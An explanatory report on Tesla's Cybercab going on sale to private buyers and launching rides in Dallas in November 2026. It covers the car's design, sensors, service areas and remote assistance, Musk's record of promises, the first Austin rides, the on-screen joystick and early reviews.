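# Tesla's sale of the Cybercab to private buyers and its Dallas launch, November 2026

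## The Cybercab and how driverless cars operate

The Cybercab is a small two-seat electric car that Tesla designed to drive itself, with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On Friday, November 13, 2026, Tesla said it was inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use, according to Reuters' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab for personal use* (2026). Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla began offering Cybercab rides there on November 19, making Dallas the second city with the service after Austin. The sale is unusual because buyers cannot drive the car themselves and because Tesla made the offer during a federal inquiry into it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces safety standards for new cars in the United States, opened the inquiry on September 3 in a notice titled *Tesla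 Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) to examine how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets those standards.

### The car

According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the car is 69 inches wide and 55.4 inches high, with 43.4 inches of legroom. The trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet (20.1 on the order page for private buyers) and up to 220 pounds. Tesla says it fits two checked suitcases and two carry-on bags. The car has no glove box or front trunk. A center touchscreen, which measures 21 inches according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* (2026), replaces most of the switches found in other cars. Riders use it to open the doors, move the seats, set the temperature and start the trip. The car has two seats, and The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* includes a complaint that a family of three would need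 two cabs.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybercab Specs Are Public* (2026) summarizes the specifications in a filing with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The car weighs 3,113 pounds and has a single 163-kilowatt motor at the front. Its battery is rated at 326 volts and 146 amp-hours, which works out to about 48 kilowatt-hours, small for a current electric car. The car covered 418 miles in the agency's laboratory test, and CleanTechnica expects the official estimate for real roads to be around 300 miles or less. Tesla eventually wants the car to charge wirelessly by parking over a pad. For now, it has an ordinary port on the rear bumper for Tesla's Supercharger network, as Notebookcheck reported, so somebody has to plug it in.

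NHTSA's notice describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls such as a brake pedal, gas pedal, steering wheel and mirrors. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire and rescue crews, describes the car as "not typically equipped" with a wheel or pedals. Neither wording rules out every manual control, and Potter mentions a hidden joystick that has already drawn federal attention.

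A rider cannot steer the car but can stop it in a few ways. Touching "Pull Over" on the screen, or pressing a Stop button between the ceiling lights, makes the car look for a safe place to stop at the roadside. The Stop button also connects the rider to Tesla's support staff, who can speak through the cabin speakers and may look through the cabin camera. In immediate danger, a rider can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, or pull over if it is moving fast. A rescue crew that needs to open the hood of a car with power has to phone Tesla.

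### Who does the driving

Many new cars can steer themselves and keep their distance from the car ahead. In most of them this is driver assistance, which means the human behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road and take over the moment the system makes a mistake. An automated driving system does all of the driving, and nobody in the car has to watch the road.

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 is the kind of driver assistance just described. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something fails. A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to certain conditions. Tesla classes the Cybercab as Level 4. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, so a Level 4 system can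 still drive badly.

Tesla sells its customers a feature called Full Self-Driving and also says its ride service, Robotaxi, runs on "Full Self-Driving technology". The customer feature needs constant human supervision, as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) points out. That report comes from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who has been among the industry's more persistent critics in Congress. Robotaxi cars carry passengers with no driver in Texas and Florida, but in the San Francisco Bay Area, Kothari notes, a driver supervises each car because of California's rules. A trip in one place is therefore poor evidence about a trip in the other. Federal crash reporting names supervised and driverless systems separately, according to a letter from Markey's office on Tesla's safety data.

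### Sensors and maps

An automated driving system must identify what is around the car, predict what those things will do next, and choose a path. Companies disagree about how much equipment the first step requires, and Tesla and Waymo disagree the most.

Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi provider, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In February 2026, its roughly 3,000 cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo installs its driving system, the Waymo Driver, in vehicles from other manufacturers, including Jaguar and Hyundai, instead of building its own. It sells rides in these vehicles to the public.

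Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, four lidar units, six radar units and an array of outside microphones (Waymo, 2024). The older Jaguars carry 29 cameras and five lidars, Electrek reported. Waymo uses several kinds of sensor because they fail in different circumstances. Cameras detect color and lettering, so they can read a traffic light or a road sign, but they need light and a clean lens. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses a second and times how long each takes to bounce back, as Built In explains. A computer uses those times to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, and because lidar supplies its own light, this works by night as well as by day. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but it also tracks how fast an object is moving and copes better with rain and snow. The microphones listen for sirens and can often locate them before the emergency vehicle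 comes into view.

Tesla uses cameras, plus microphones to detect sirens, but no lidar or radar. Some of the Cybercab's cameras are on the front fenders and on the pillars behind the doors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued for years that people drive by sight, so cameras and good enough software should be able to do the same. Cameras are also cheap, which matters a lot for a car with a list price of $29,990.

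A camera image does not directly measure distance, so the software has to infer it. When glare, fog or darkness degrades the image, a camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to check the inference against. Waymo (2026) makes this its main argument for combining sensors, saying that lidar and radar fill in where a camera's view is poor. Waymo is not a neutral party, and its argument is about how a system should be designed rather than a test of the two systems on the same roads.

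Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), whose April version covers its Model Y robotaxis, describes cars that can work day and night and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. Tesla does not intend them for heavy rain, flooding or icy roads. Waymo presents its newest system as fit for places with extreme winter weather. The Cybercab also needs clear glass, and riders cannot turn its climate system off completely because air may have to keep flowing to "help maintain visibility for Cybercab".

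The companies also differ over maps. According to Waymo (2020), its staff manually drive cars with sensors down every street before it opens a new area. Lidar records the street in three dimensions. Waymo then processes the recording into a map that includes speed limits, lane lines and the positions of traffic signals, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. Because the map already contains the street's permanent features, a car can use most of its computing power for what has changed, such as a pedestrian or a parked truck. This work takes labor, since someone has to survey each new district and correct the map when a street changes.

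Tesla does not use a lidar survey of this kind. Its cars plan a route on a navigation map and identify lanes, signs and signals largely from camera images as they drive. If that works well enough, the company can enter a new city without months of surveying, and in principle it could sell a car that works on any road. The sensor dispute matters for private ownership because a company that sells rides can spread the cost of lidar and mapping over years of fares and keep its cars on the streets it has mapped, while a private buyer pays for the hardware up front and will want the car to go wherever they live and work.

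### Service areas

So far, Tesla, like its competitors, confines its driverless cars to service areas, which are zones drawn on a map. Its robotaxi app accepts only destinations inside the service area.

Engineers use a broader term, the operational design domain, for all the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including road type, weather, time of day and often place. Some companies include mapped areas in the definition. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, describes its domain as a set of designated areas that it has mapped beforehand. Tesla's definition in the April plan is much wider, covering all public roads, including freeways and rural roads, as well as parking lots, garages and car washes. Yet the Robotaxi service runs only in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, with supervised cars in the Bay Area as well. By Tesla's own description, then, the system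 can handle a much larger area than these zones, and the company chooses where to set the boundary.

Starting in a small area lets a company learn a limited set of streets and find faults there before they can appear everywhere at once. Fortune (2025) listed the usual precautions during a rollout, such as keeping cars off highways, putting an employee in a passenger or back seat, or carrying only friends and family at first. A compact zone also keeps the cars near the people who charge and clean them and retrieve them when they break down. State laws also differ, and Kothari attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to fewer regulatory obstacles there.

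Because the boundary is set in software, a company can expand or shrink it at any time. For example, under Tesla's plan for police and fire crews, an officer at a road closure can phone Tesla with the location, and Tesla will then keep its robotaxis from operating within 1,000 feet of it for about an hour, or longer if the officer asks.

Potter reports that Tesla's terms restrict privately owned Cybercabs to supported service areas, which are limited and can change. An owner who reaches the boundary cannot take over and keep driving, as they could in most cars. The restriction therefore affects owners more than taxi passengers, who can take another taxi.

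### Remote assistance

Inside its zone, a driverless car still encounters situations that its software cannot resolve, such as a policeman waving traffic through a red light or a delivery truck that may or may not be about to move. The companies employ remote staff to help. According to Markey's office, they step in when the system cannot proceed or is uncertain how to. They generally offer guidance or approve a maneuver, and leave steering, braking and acceleration to the car.

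Waymo insists on calling its remote staff's help "advice". According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), staff do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a specific question, a person answers, and the driving system can use or reject the answer. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which is tolerable for advice but would be worrying if staff were steering. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Markey some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but that this had never happened outside training.

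Tesla goes further by letting its staff take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* (2026) quotes a letter in which the company describes this as a last resort in rare cases.

It is hard to establish how rarely staff intervene. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all seven declined to answer. Waymo's staffing suggests a rough upper limit. It had about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is too few to drive the fleet by remote control. But if each question took half a minute to answer, they could have dealt with nearly three per car every hour.

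Advice from a remote assistant can cause harm even though the car does not have to follow it. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

Driverless cars also depend on their connection to remote assistants. Several companies told Markey that their cars will often pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time, and Tesla's robotaxis do much the same when they lose their connection. If a stranded Model Y is blocking the road and Tesla's staff cannot move it remotely, they can unlock its controls so that a police officer or firefighter can drive it away. An officer could not do this with a Cybercab, because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

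## Tesla's promise of owner-run robotaxis, from 2016 to August 2026

For about ten years, Tesla has talked about selling the public a self-driving car, and for most of that time the main attraction was that the car would earn money. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that once regulators approved "true self-driving", an owner would tap a button in Tesla's phone app to add the car to a shared fleet. The car would carry paying passengers while its owner was at work or on vacation. Musk reasoned that because most people use their cars for only 5 to 10 percent of the day, a car that could work the rest of the time should be worth several times as much to them. The fares would cover a good part of the monthly loan or lease payment and at times exceed it. Tesla would run its own cars only in cities where customers had not supplied enough.

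Musk set no date in the plan. He warned that the software would take much longer than the hardware, and he expected regulators around the world to require roughly 6 billion miles of driving before giving approval. Tesla's cars were then recording just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, 6 billion miles would take about five and a half years, until early 2022, though a growing fleet would reach that total sooner. Electrek's *Tesla plans a ‘shared autonomous fleet’ for owners to make money* (2016) gave a shorter estimate of two to three years, based on Musk's earlier statements.

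### A million robotaxis in 2020

Musk was much less cautious at Autonomy Day, a Tesla investor event on April 22, 2019. "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road," The Drive quoted him as saying. Most of these would be customers' ordinary Teslas. Musk said every car Tesla was then building had the necessary equipment and would need only an over-the-air software update.

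Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event*, reported a more modest version, in which more than a million Teslas would have the technology by mid-2020 and Tesla would switch it on sometime that year. The versions differ because Tesla could build a million cars with the right cameras and computers even if none of them ever carried a passenger without a driver. In both versions, Musk said regulators had to approve, and he did not expect them to do so everywhere.

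He also said the average robotaxi would make $30,000 a year in gross profit, of which Tesla would keep 30 percent, much as Apple takes a cut of App Store sales. That would leave the owner $21,000. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reported that the owner would earn the full $30,000, with Tesla taking 25 to 30 percent of revenue, so it was unclear even that day whether the figure was before or after Tesla's share. When someone asked where some of the figures came from, Musk answered, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to a reporter's post that appears in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

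Tesla nonetheless acted on the forecast. It did not let customers who leased a Model 3 buy the car when the lease ended, because it planned to use the car in its own network, Transport Topics reported in *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla’s Costly New Calling*. Investors were less convinced, and Tesla's share price fell nearly 4 percent that day.

The million robotaxis did not appear in 2020 or in any year since. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, puts total deliveries at 9.7 million cars and active Full Self-Driving subscriptions at 1.48 million at the end of June 2026. So more than a million Teslas now have a version of the driving software Musk described, but it still needs a human at the wheel.

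In April 2026, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still described the company's efforts to "eventually" bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars. Musk told investors that month that this would "probably" happen in the fourth quarter, Quartz (2026) reported. Owners cannot yet join the fleet, so the figure of $21,000 a year for an owner's earnings remains untested.

### The Cybercab unveiling and the Brownlee bet

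In 2024 Musk made the promise about a new car, the Cybercab. Tesla had planned to show it on August 8 but postponed the event for what Musk called an important design change. On October 10, at a film studio in Burbank, California, he rode to the stage in one and presented 20 of them. "And you’ll be able to buy one," he told the crowd, at an expected cost of under $30,000, according to Fortune (2024). He repeated the 2016 argument about idle cars, this time saying that a self-driving car might be used five or even ten times as much, and promised that owners could earn money from rides when they weren't using the car.

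He gave the date as "before 2027" and said he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames". Reporters have since interpreted that date differently. Fortune took it as the date when the car would reach the market. Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, took it as the start of production, and Carscoops as the start of high-volume production. Tesla has clearly started production, as the production record below shows, but it has not yet brought the car to market or started high-volume production.

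Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube as MKBHD, thought Tesla would not sell a Cybercab to a customer for $30,000 or less before 2027, and said he would shave his head on camera if he was wrong. Musk staked nothing. In February 2026 a user on X put these terms to Musk and asked whether he was saying that such a sale would happen. Musk answered "Yes", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk reveals price of Tesla's Cybercab*. Electrek's *Tesla fans think this reviewer will have to shave his hair* (2026) said fans should calm down because they would almost certainly never see Brownlee's bare head.

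That prediction looked safer in February than in November, when Tesla opened orders at $29,990, $10 under the limit. Musk called Brownlee a chicken, and Brownlee ordered a car, as Malik (2026) reported in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*. The argument then became whether taking an order counts as selling. Brownlee said he would "honor the spirit of the bet" if the car shipped by December, according to Renesis (2026) in *Marques Brownlee shares an update on his Tesla Cybercab order*. On December 3 he still had not conceded, saying Tesla had yet to meet the terms, according to MaGee (2026) in *YouTuber Orders Tesla Cybercab After Elon Musk Calls Him 'Chicken'*.

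*Elon Musk promises Tesla will ‘sell a few Cybercabs this month’* (Renesis, 2026) reported on December 4 that Musk said Tesla would "sell a few Cybercabs this month" because of a bet "made by a certain individual, and I hate losing bets". Selling a handful of cars would be enough to win the bet, but it would be little evidence of whether an ordinary buyer can get one.

### Driverless rides in Austin

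Tesla opened its Robotaxi ride service in Austin in June 2025, while the Cybercab was still a prototype. The service began with about a dozen Model Ys, which are five-seat cars with normal controls, in a small area. Saleem (2025) reported that each car had a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat and that a team of remote operators was ready to take over in an emergency. The employee in the car, called a safety monitor, watches how it drives and can intervene.

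The service Tesla launched in June was closer to a trial with paying riders than to a public taxi service. Only invited people could ride, and many of them were devoted fans of the company. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, had a contract on a June launch that required Tesla to open the service to all Austin residents. On June 30, bettors gave that a 2 percent chance (Fortune, 2025).

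Musk then said repeatedly that Tesla would offer rides without monitors by the end of 2025. On January 22, 2026, three weeks after that deadline, he announced that rides with no monitor in the car had begun. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, said that "a few" cars in the fleet were running without monitors and that their share would grow. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reasonably called it a milestone, but a rider's video showed Tesla staff following in a chase car, as The Drive (2026) reported. On a call with investors on January 28, Musk said the rides no longer had a chase car, according to MarketBeat.

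Rides without a monitor were also hard to find. Electrek (2026) reported that David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, traveled to Austin to get one and took 42 trips, all with a monitor on board. On his last five, the monitor sat in the driver's seat. Fortune (2026) quoted Musk describing the monitor-free trips as "randomly selected paid rides". If one ride in ten had been monitor-free and the choice was random, the chance of 42 monitored rides in a row would be only about 1 percent. The true share in those days was therefore probably well below a tenth, although one man's trips, at times and places he chose, are too limited a sample to be sure.

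By August, Robotaxi Tracker, a website where riders log their trips, had recorded 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks, in 54 different cars, all without a monitor. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) gave the finding more credence because it did not come from Tesla, and noted an August 18 post in which an enthusiast counted a 94th driverless car in the city. The site's creator, Ethan McKanna, said only that Austin had "seemingly" stopped its supervised rides, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. The tracker covers only trips that its users log, but the change from none out of 42 rides without a monitor to 170 out of 170 suggests that routine monitoring in Austin ended about seven months after Musk's announcement.

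### Other cities in Texas, Florida and California

Musk's forecasts of how far the service would spread were much further off. In July 2025 he estimated that half of the US population might have access to driverless Tesla rides by the end of the year. He later narrowed the goal to the eight to ten largest metropolitan areas, and Tesla missed that too, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. At the start of 2026, Austin was still the only city with the Robotaxi service proper. Musk then forecast that Tesla would have driverless cars in 25 to 50 percent of the country by the end of 2026.

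Tesla itself set a smaller target and came closer to meeting it. In January the company planned to enter seven more US cities in the first half of 2026, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings*. In April it launched in Houston and, with the Model Y, in Dallas. That month it told investors to expect launches in Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas before midyear. Tesla launched in the three Florida cities in July, a few weeks late, but its second-quarter report still listed Phoenix and Las Vegas as "Preparations Underway". By November Tesla had added Fort Worth and San Antonio, according to Kothari, but neither Phoenix nor Las Vegas was on the list of cities with rides.

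By Tesla's account, the Texas and Florida launches had no monitors from the start, so the company did not repeat Austin's long supervised phase in each new place. This is progress, but a launch can cover only a small part of a city with a few cars, and Tesla's list of cities does not give the fleet size in each.

Tesla has offered rides in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2025, but the cars there still have drivers. Bloomberg News reported in January 2026 that Tesla had not yet applied for California's permit to test cars without drivers. Tesla still includes the Bay Area cars in its totals. The 500 robotaxis Musk reported to investors in January included cars in both Austin and the Bay Area, and most had an employee inside. Tesla's claim in July to be live in "seven major metros" also includes the Bay Area, which leaves six with driverless rides.

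### The start of Cybercab production

Tesla was better at meeting its production dates. Musk told investors on an October 2025 call that Cybercab production would begin in the second quarter of 2026, Teslarati reported. On February 17, 2026, Tesla posted a photograph of its Texas factory staff around the first Cybercab from the production line. Carscoops' *Tesla Rolls Out First Cybercab As Musk Confirms Pricing* noted that this was ahead of Musk's April date but judged the car almost certainly a pilot build, made to test the line and not for a customer. Tesla's own reports support that judgment. The company listed the Cybercab under pilot production in April and later reported that production proper had begun during the second quarter. It tested these cars on public roads that quarter and began giving employees rides on the factory grounds in July.

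In October 2026, Hogan wrote in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Tesla had produced a few hundred Cybercabs for development. Tesla says its production line has a capacity of more than 125,000 cars a year, enough to build about that many in a day, but warns that capacity is not the same as the current rate.

Tesla built the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, as planned. Musk had described it as having "no steering wheel or pedals" on the October 2025 call, Longport reported. Tesla has since made plans for a Model Y without a wheel or pedals for its ride service. The change came later than Musk predicted in 2019, when he said Tesla would "probably" stop making cars with steering wheels within two years. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla built 442,936 Model 3 and Model Y cars, which still have steering wheels.

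Tesla's 2016 plan was for customers' cars to make up the robotaxi fleet, with Tesla adding its own where there were too few. By July 2026, Tesla was calling the Cybercab the "workhorse of our Robotaxi fleet", and the service used no customers' cars.

Musk's promises have been most reliable on manufacturing and least reliable on how soon large numbers of cars would drive without supervision. Where he or Tesla revised a promise, the table gives the later date, unless the revision scaled back the original goal.

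| Promise | Date promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million robotaxis, many of them owners' cars | 2020 | Missed; owners' cars still could not join in August 2026 |
| End of production of cars with steering wheels | About 2021 | Missed |
| Driverless rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Rides without a safety monitor in Austin | End of 2025 | Three weeks late for a few cars; apparently all cars by August 2026 |
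| Seven more cities | Mid-2026 | Two on time, three in July 2026, two still not open in November |
| Start of Cybercab production | Second quarter of 2026 | Met |
| Cybercab on sale for under $30,000 | Before 2027 | Orders opened in November 2026; deliveries still awaited on December 4 |

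## The first public Cybercab rides, Austin, September 2026

Tesla added the Cybercab to its Austin ride service on Thursday, September 3, 2026, the day NHTSA opened its inquiry into the car's certification. The first rides went to influencers and Tesla loyalists at an invitation-only event that evening, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026). Jewiss thought the event was more like an employee celebration with a short speech than a product launch. Public rides began at 5 p.m. the next day, according to Alvarez's *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4* (2026). Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said "Anyone can take rides," according to Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*.

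Tesla did not disclose how many Cybercabs were carrying passengers. It had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). The number of cars in use may have been much smaller. Condon (2026), in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, cites a Robotaxi Tracker count of just over 200 Tesla cars running without safety drivers across six cities in Texas and Florida. Either many registered cars were idle or the tracker's users had not seen them.

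*Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Cybercab operated only in "limited areas of Austin", while the rest of the network kept using the Model Y. Both cars use the same app, and Tesla says it chooses which to send based on availability and group size. Riders cannot insist on a Cybercab, according to *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (Moon, 2026). The hours are less certain. *Tesla Drops Cybercab Tutorial Video as Austin Rides Go Live* (Basenor, 2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, describes limited hours at launch and repeats an enthusiast's claim that round-the-clock service was about a month away, which Tesla had not announced.

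Fares rise and fall with demand. At the launch, Tesla executives promised "a first-class experience at coach price", and one early comparison supported this. A rider who looked up a trip to a well-known Austin bar saw $7.77 for a Cybercab, 36 percent less than the $12.10 for a Model Y. The example comes from *手动也能开走？！特斯拉Cybercab“隐藏方向盘”曝光* (杰西卡, 2026), a Chinese technology press article that collected riders' posts from the first week. But as weekend demand rose, another rider's screenshots showed a Cybercab costing more than either a Model Y or an Uber, with a wait of nearly an hour.

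### A ride from booking to drop-off

Tesla published a rider guide on September 4 that describes how a trip should go. The rider opens the Robotaxi app, enters a destination inside the service area shown on the map, checks the fare and the wait, and confirms. The app gives the rider a color to look for on the front light bar of the approaching car, and Tesla also tells riders to check the license plate. The car parks, flashes its hazard lights and opens the nearer door when it detects the phone of the person who booked. The door swings outward and upward, so it stays shut if the car detects something in the way. The rider can override this by holding a button on the outside. Bags go in the trunk, which opens from the app or with a switch under its handle.

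Riders can sit in either seat. The door closes once they buckle up, and a motor takes the slack out of the belt. When everyone is buckled in and the doors and trunk are shut, a rider touches "Start Ride" on the screen. The car may pull over or cancel the trip if it detects that a rider is misusing a belt. Tesla also wants riders to sit upright, with their feet flat on the floor and the seat back less than 35 degrees from vertical.

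Children under 13 may not ride "at this time". Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* allow teenagers from 13 to 17 to ride only as guests with a parent's consent. Tesla nonetheless gives instructions for fitting booster seats, and Jewiss describes a cabin radar that can distinguish a child seat from an adult and switch the front airbags on or off accordingly. Tesla probably expects to admit younger children eventually.

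During the trip, the screen shows the route's progress and offers music and games. Riders have to use the phone app to change the destination.

A rider can end a trip early by touching "Pull Over" in the app or in the car, though on a highway the car may take a while to stop. Tesla reserves the Stop button for emergencies and warns that using the door lever when there is no immediate danger could cause a crash. A light pull on the lever during the ride does not stop the car.

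After a crash, the car should brake to a stop, unlock its doors, turn on its hazard lights, disconnect the high-voltage battery and call Tesla's support staff. Tesla says in *Get Support With Robotaxi* that it will call 911 if nobody in the car answers. The door lever still works if the car loses power, but the door may be heavy and the window may shatter. Tesla tells riders to turn their heads away before pulling the lever.

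On an ordinary trip, the car parks at the destination and flashes its hazard lights again. The rider touches "Open" on the screen or lifts the lever gently, takes any bags from the trunk and completes the trip in the app. The doors then close by themselves. Tesla uses the cabin camera to check for mess and forgotten belongings before the next passenger.

### Moving a car that is stuck

Tesla gave its fullest account of what its remote staff are allowed to do in a letter dated March 26, 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. The letter predates public Cybercab rides, so some details may have changed with the new car.

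Tesla's remote assistants work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. They watch a queue of requests, and internal software assigns them to a car, so they cannot connect to one whenever they like. If a rider requested help, they talk to the rider. If the request came from the driving system, they can give it guidance or change the car's path. They can also send it single commands, such as to creep a short distance forward or backward, lock or unlock the doors, restart a system or go to a different destination. The car sends video, sound and technical data over an encrypted link.

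Tesla says in its letter that the car must slow to 2 miles an hour or less before an assistant can resort to driving it remotely, but elsewhere in the letter the company says the car must be stationary. The driving system must also grant access, and the software checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands.

Tesla would not tell Senator Edward J. Markey how long the signal takes to travel between car and assistant. A report from his office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles an hour, the most Tesla allows, a car covers about 4.4 feet in that time. That could matter a good deal beside a pedestrian, but it is much less alarming than the same delay at traffic speed. The connection may also fail. In its launch video, Tesla promised the cars would soon have hardware for Starlink, the satellite internet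 service, which could help where the phone network is weak.

If remote driving fails, somebody has to go to the car. Tesla allows police and fire crews to push a Cybercab a very short distance, for example when it is stuck at an intersection. A uniformed officer first contacts Tesla's support line and shows a badge to the camera on the door pillar. The car must be in neutral, because pushing it otherwise can overheat the motor and create a risk of electric shock. It also needs power from its low-voltage battery. If that battery is flat, the crew needs a 48-volt supply to revive it, and an ordinary 12-volt jump pack will not work. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 miles an hour.

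A tow truck must carry the car with all four wheels off the ground because the motor can generate electricity when the wheels turn. The tow truck driver unscrews the front license plate to reach a tow strap and, if needed, turns the front tires by hand to line the car up.

Officers cannot take the wheel of a Cybercab as they could in a Model Y, but they may be able to drive it some other way instead of pushing it. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet*, a short guide for emergency crews, uniformed responders can ask the company's support staff for control of the car to move it briefly. Tesla also tries to make such rescues less common. The Autopian, citing Tesla's guidance for responders, reports that the company seems to have trained the Cybercab to follow hand signals and paths marked with traffic cones.

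### The on-screen joystick

Passengers soon found what looked like a way to drive the car manually. On September 7, Matthew Skrzypczak posted a video of a Cybercab whose touchscreen showed a virtual joystick in place of the usual welcome. *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually* (Lambert, 2026) describes buttons beside the joystick for opening the doors and calling support, and a live view from the cameras around the car. Skrzypczak tried to drive off, but the car did not move.

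David Moss, the enthusiast who had taken 42 monitored rides in Austin that winter, had the same experience and could not open any of the car's apps. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) suggested, based on the layout, that a driver would swipe up or down to go forward or back, and sideways to turn.

Tesla had never shown this mode in public and, by September 9, had not explained why passengers were seeing it, so most press accounts of its purpose were inference. Lambert concluded that staff use it to move cars around depots and out of tight spots. EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026) likewise said that employees "seemingly" reposition cars with it.

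A person inside a Cybercab can drive it from the touchscreen. The best evidence is a video from August 30, four days before the launch. According to 杰西卡, a Cybercab testing automatic parking at an Austin Supercharger had stopped slightly out of place, so the charging cable would not reach. A staff member inside opened the manual controls on the screen, drove out of the space and backed in again.

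The August video may also explain what the passengers saw. Some camera images on Skrzypczak's screen had frozen on an earlier stop at a Supercharger, and there were chargers near Moss's car. Someone may have used the joystick while charging the cars and failed to switch it off, or the software may not have returned to its normal screen. It is also unclear why the controls did nothing. They may require an employee's authorization, as 杰西卡 suggests, but Skrzypczak's screen also showed a prompt to close the doors, and an open door might have kept the car from moving.

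Citing an InsideEVs report on Tesla's manual for responders, Jalopnik took the joystick to be the control that police and firefighters can request. That is plausible, but Tesla's June instructions for moving a stopped Cybercab do not mention a joystick.

Tesla needed a substitute for a steering wheel well before the launch. InsideEVs reported in *Tesla’s CyberCab Can Be Driven With An Xbox-Like Controller* that someone in the front seat appeared to be controlling a prototype at the Petersen Museum, and that unnamed sources said the car could work with a video-game-style controller. Some test Cybercabs also have an ordinary steering wheel and pedals on the left side.

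### What riders and reviewers found

The first reviews were favorable, but they came from riders Tesla had invited. One found the car spacious and soft and the ride very smooth, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Even after the service opened to everyone, the first people to try it were unlikely to be typical of the public. In a February Pew Research Center survey, which Condon cites, only 7 percent of US adults said they would be very or extremely comfortable in a driverless car, while seven in ten said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

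A reporter for the car magazine MotorTrend ran a more useful test, taking five rides in about 24 hours. According to 杰西卡, the reporter found that booking was much like using Uber or Lyft and that the rides were quiet and smooth. On one trip another vehicle cut in suddenly, and the Cybercab stopped by itself to avoid it. That is a good sign, because nobody could have arranged the hazard for a demonstration.

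Five good rides are weak evidence of reliability. If 45 percent of all Cybercab rides had a noticeable fault, a reporter who took five at random would have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. Ruling out a fault rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 rides in a row without a fault. Serious crashes are far rarer than awkward stops or poor routes, and detecting a difference in the rate of serious crashes takes millions of miles. Tesla's whole driverless fleet had only just passed 1 million miles when public Cybercab rides began, and Model Ys had driven most of them.

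The faults riders reported in the first week were mainly service problems. The long wait and high fare on a busy weekend are unsurprising with no more than 45 cars, and Tesla could fix both by adding more. The joystick screens were more worrying because they showed that Tesla had sent at least two cars to passengers without restoring the normal display. The parking error at the Supercharger was minor, but robotaxis have to visit Superchargers often. A person had to correct the error, which an owner without access to the staff controls could not do.

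The best-known critic, the British television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, came in November. He rode in a Cybercab in Texas, and the car site Motor1, which also published Potter's article on the sale, headlined its story "Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride". Clarkson is an entertainer with a long record of harsh car reviews, and "alarming" is a headline writer's word. Still, one ride with a fault can be stronger evidence that the fault exists than five smooth rides are that it doesn't, because a fault has to happen only once to show that it is possible. Neither Clarkson's ride nor MotorTrend's five can show how often it happens.

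## Whether a car without pedals or a steering wheel meets federal standards
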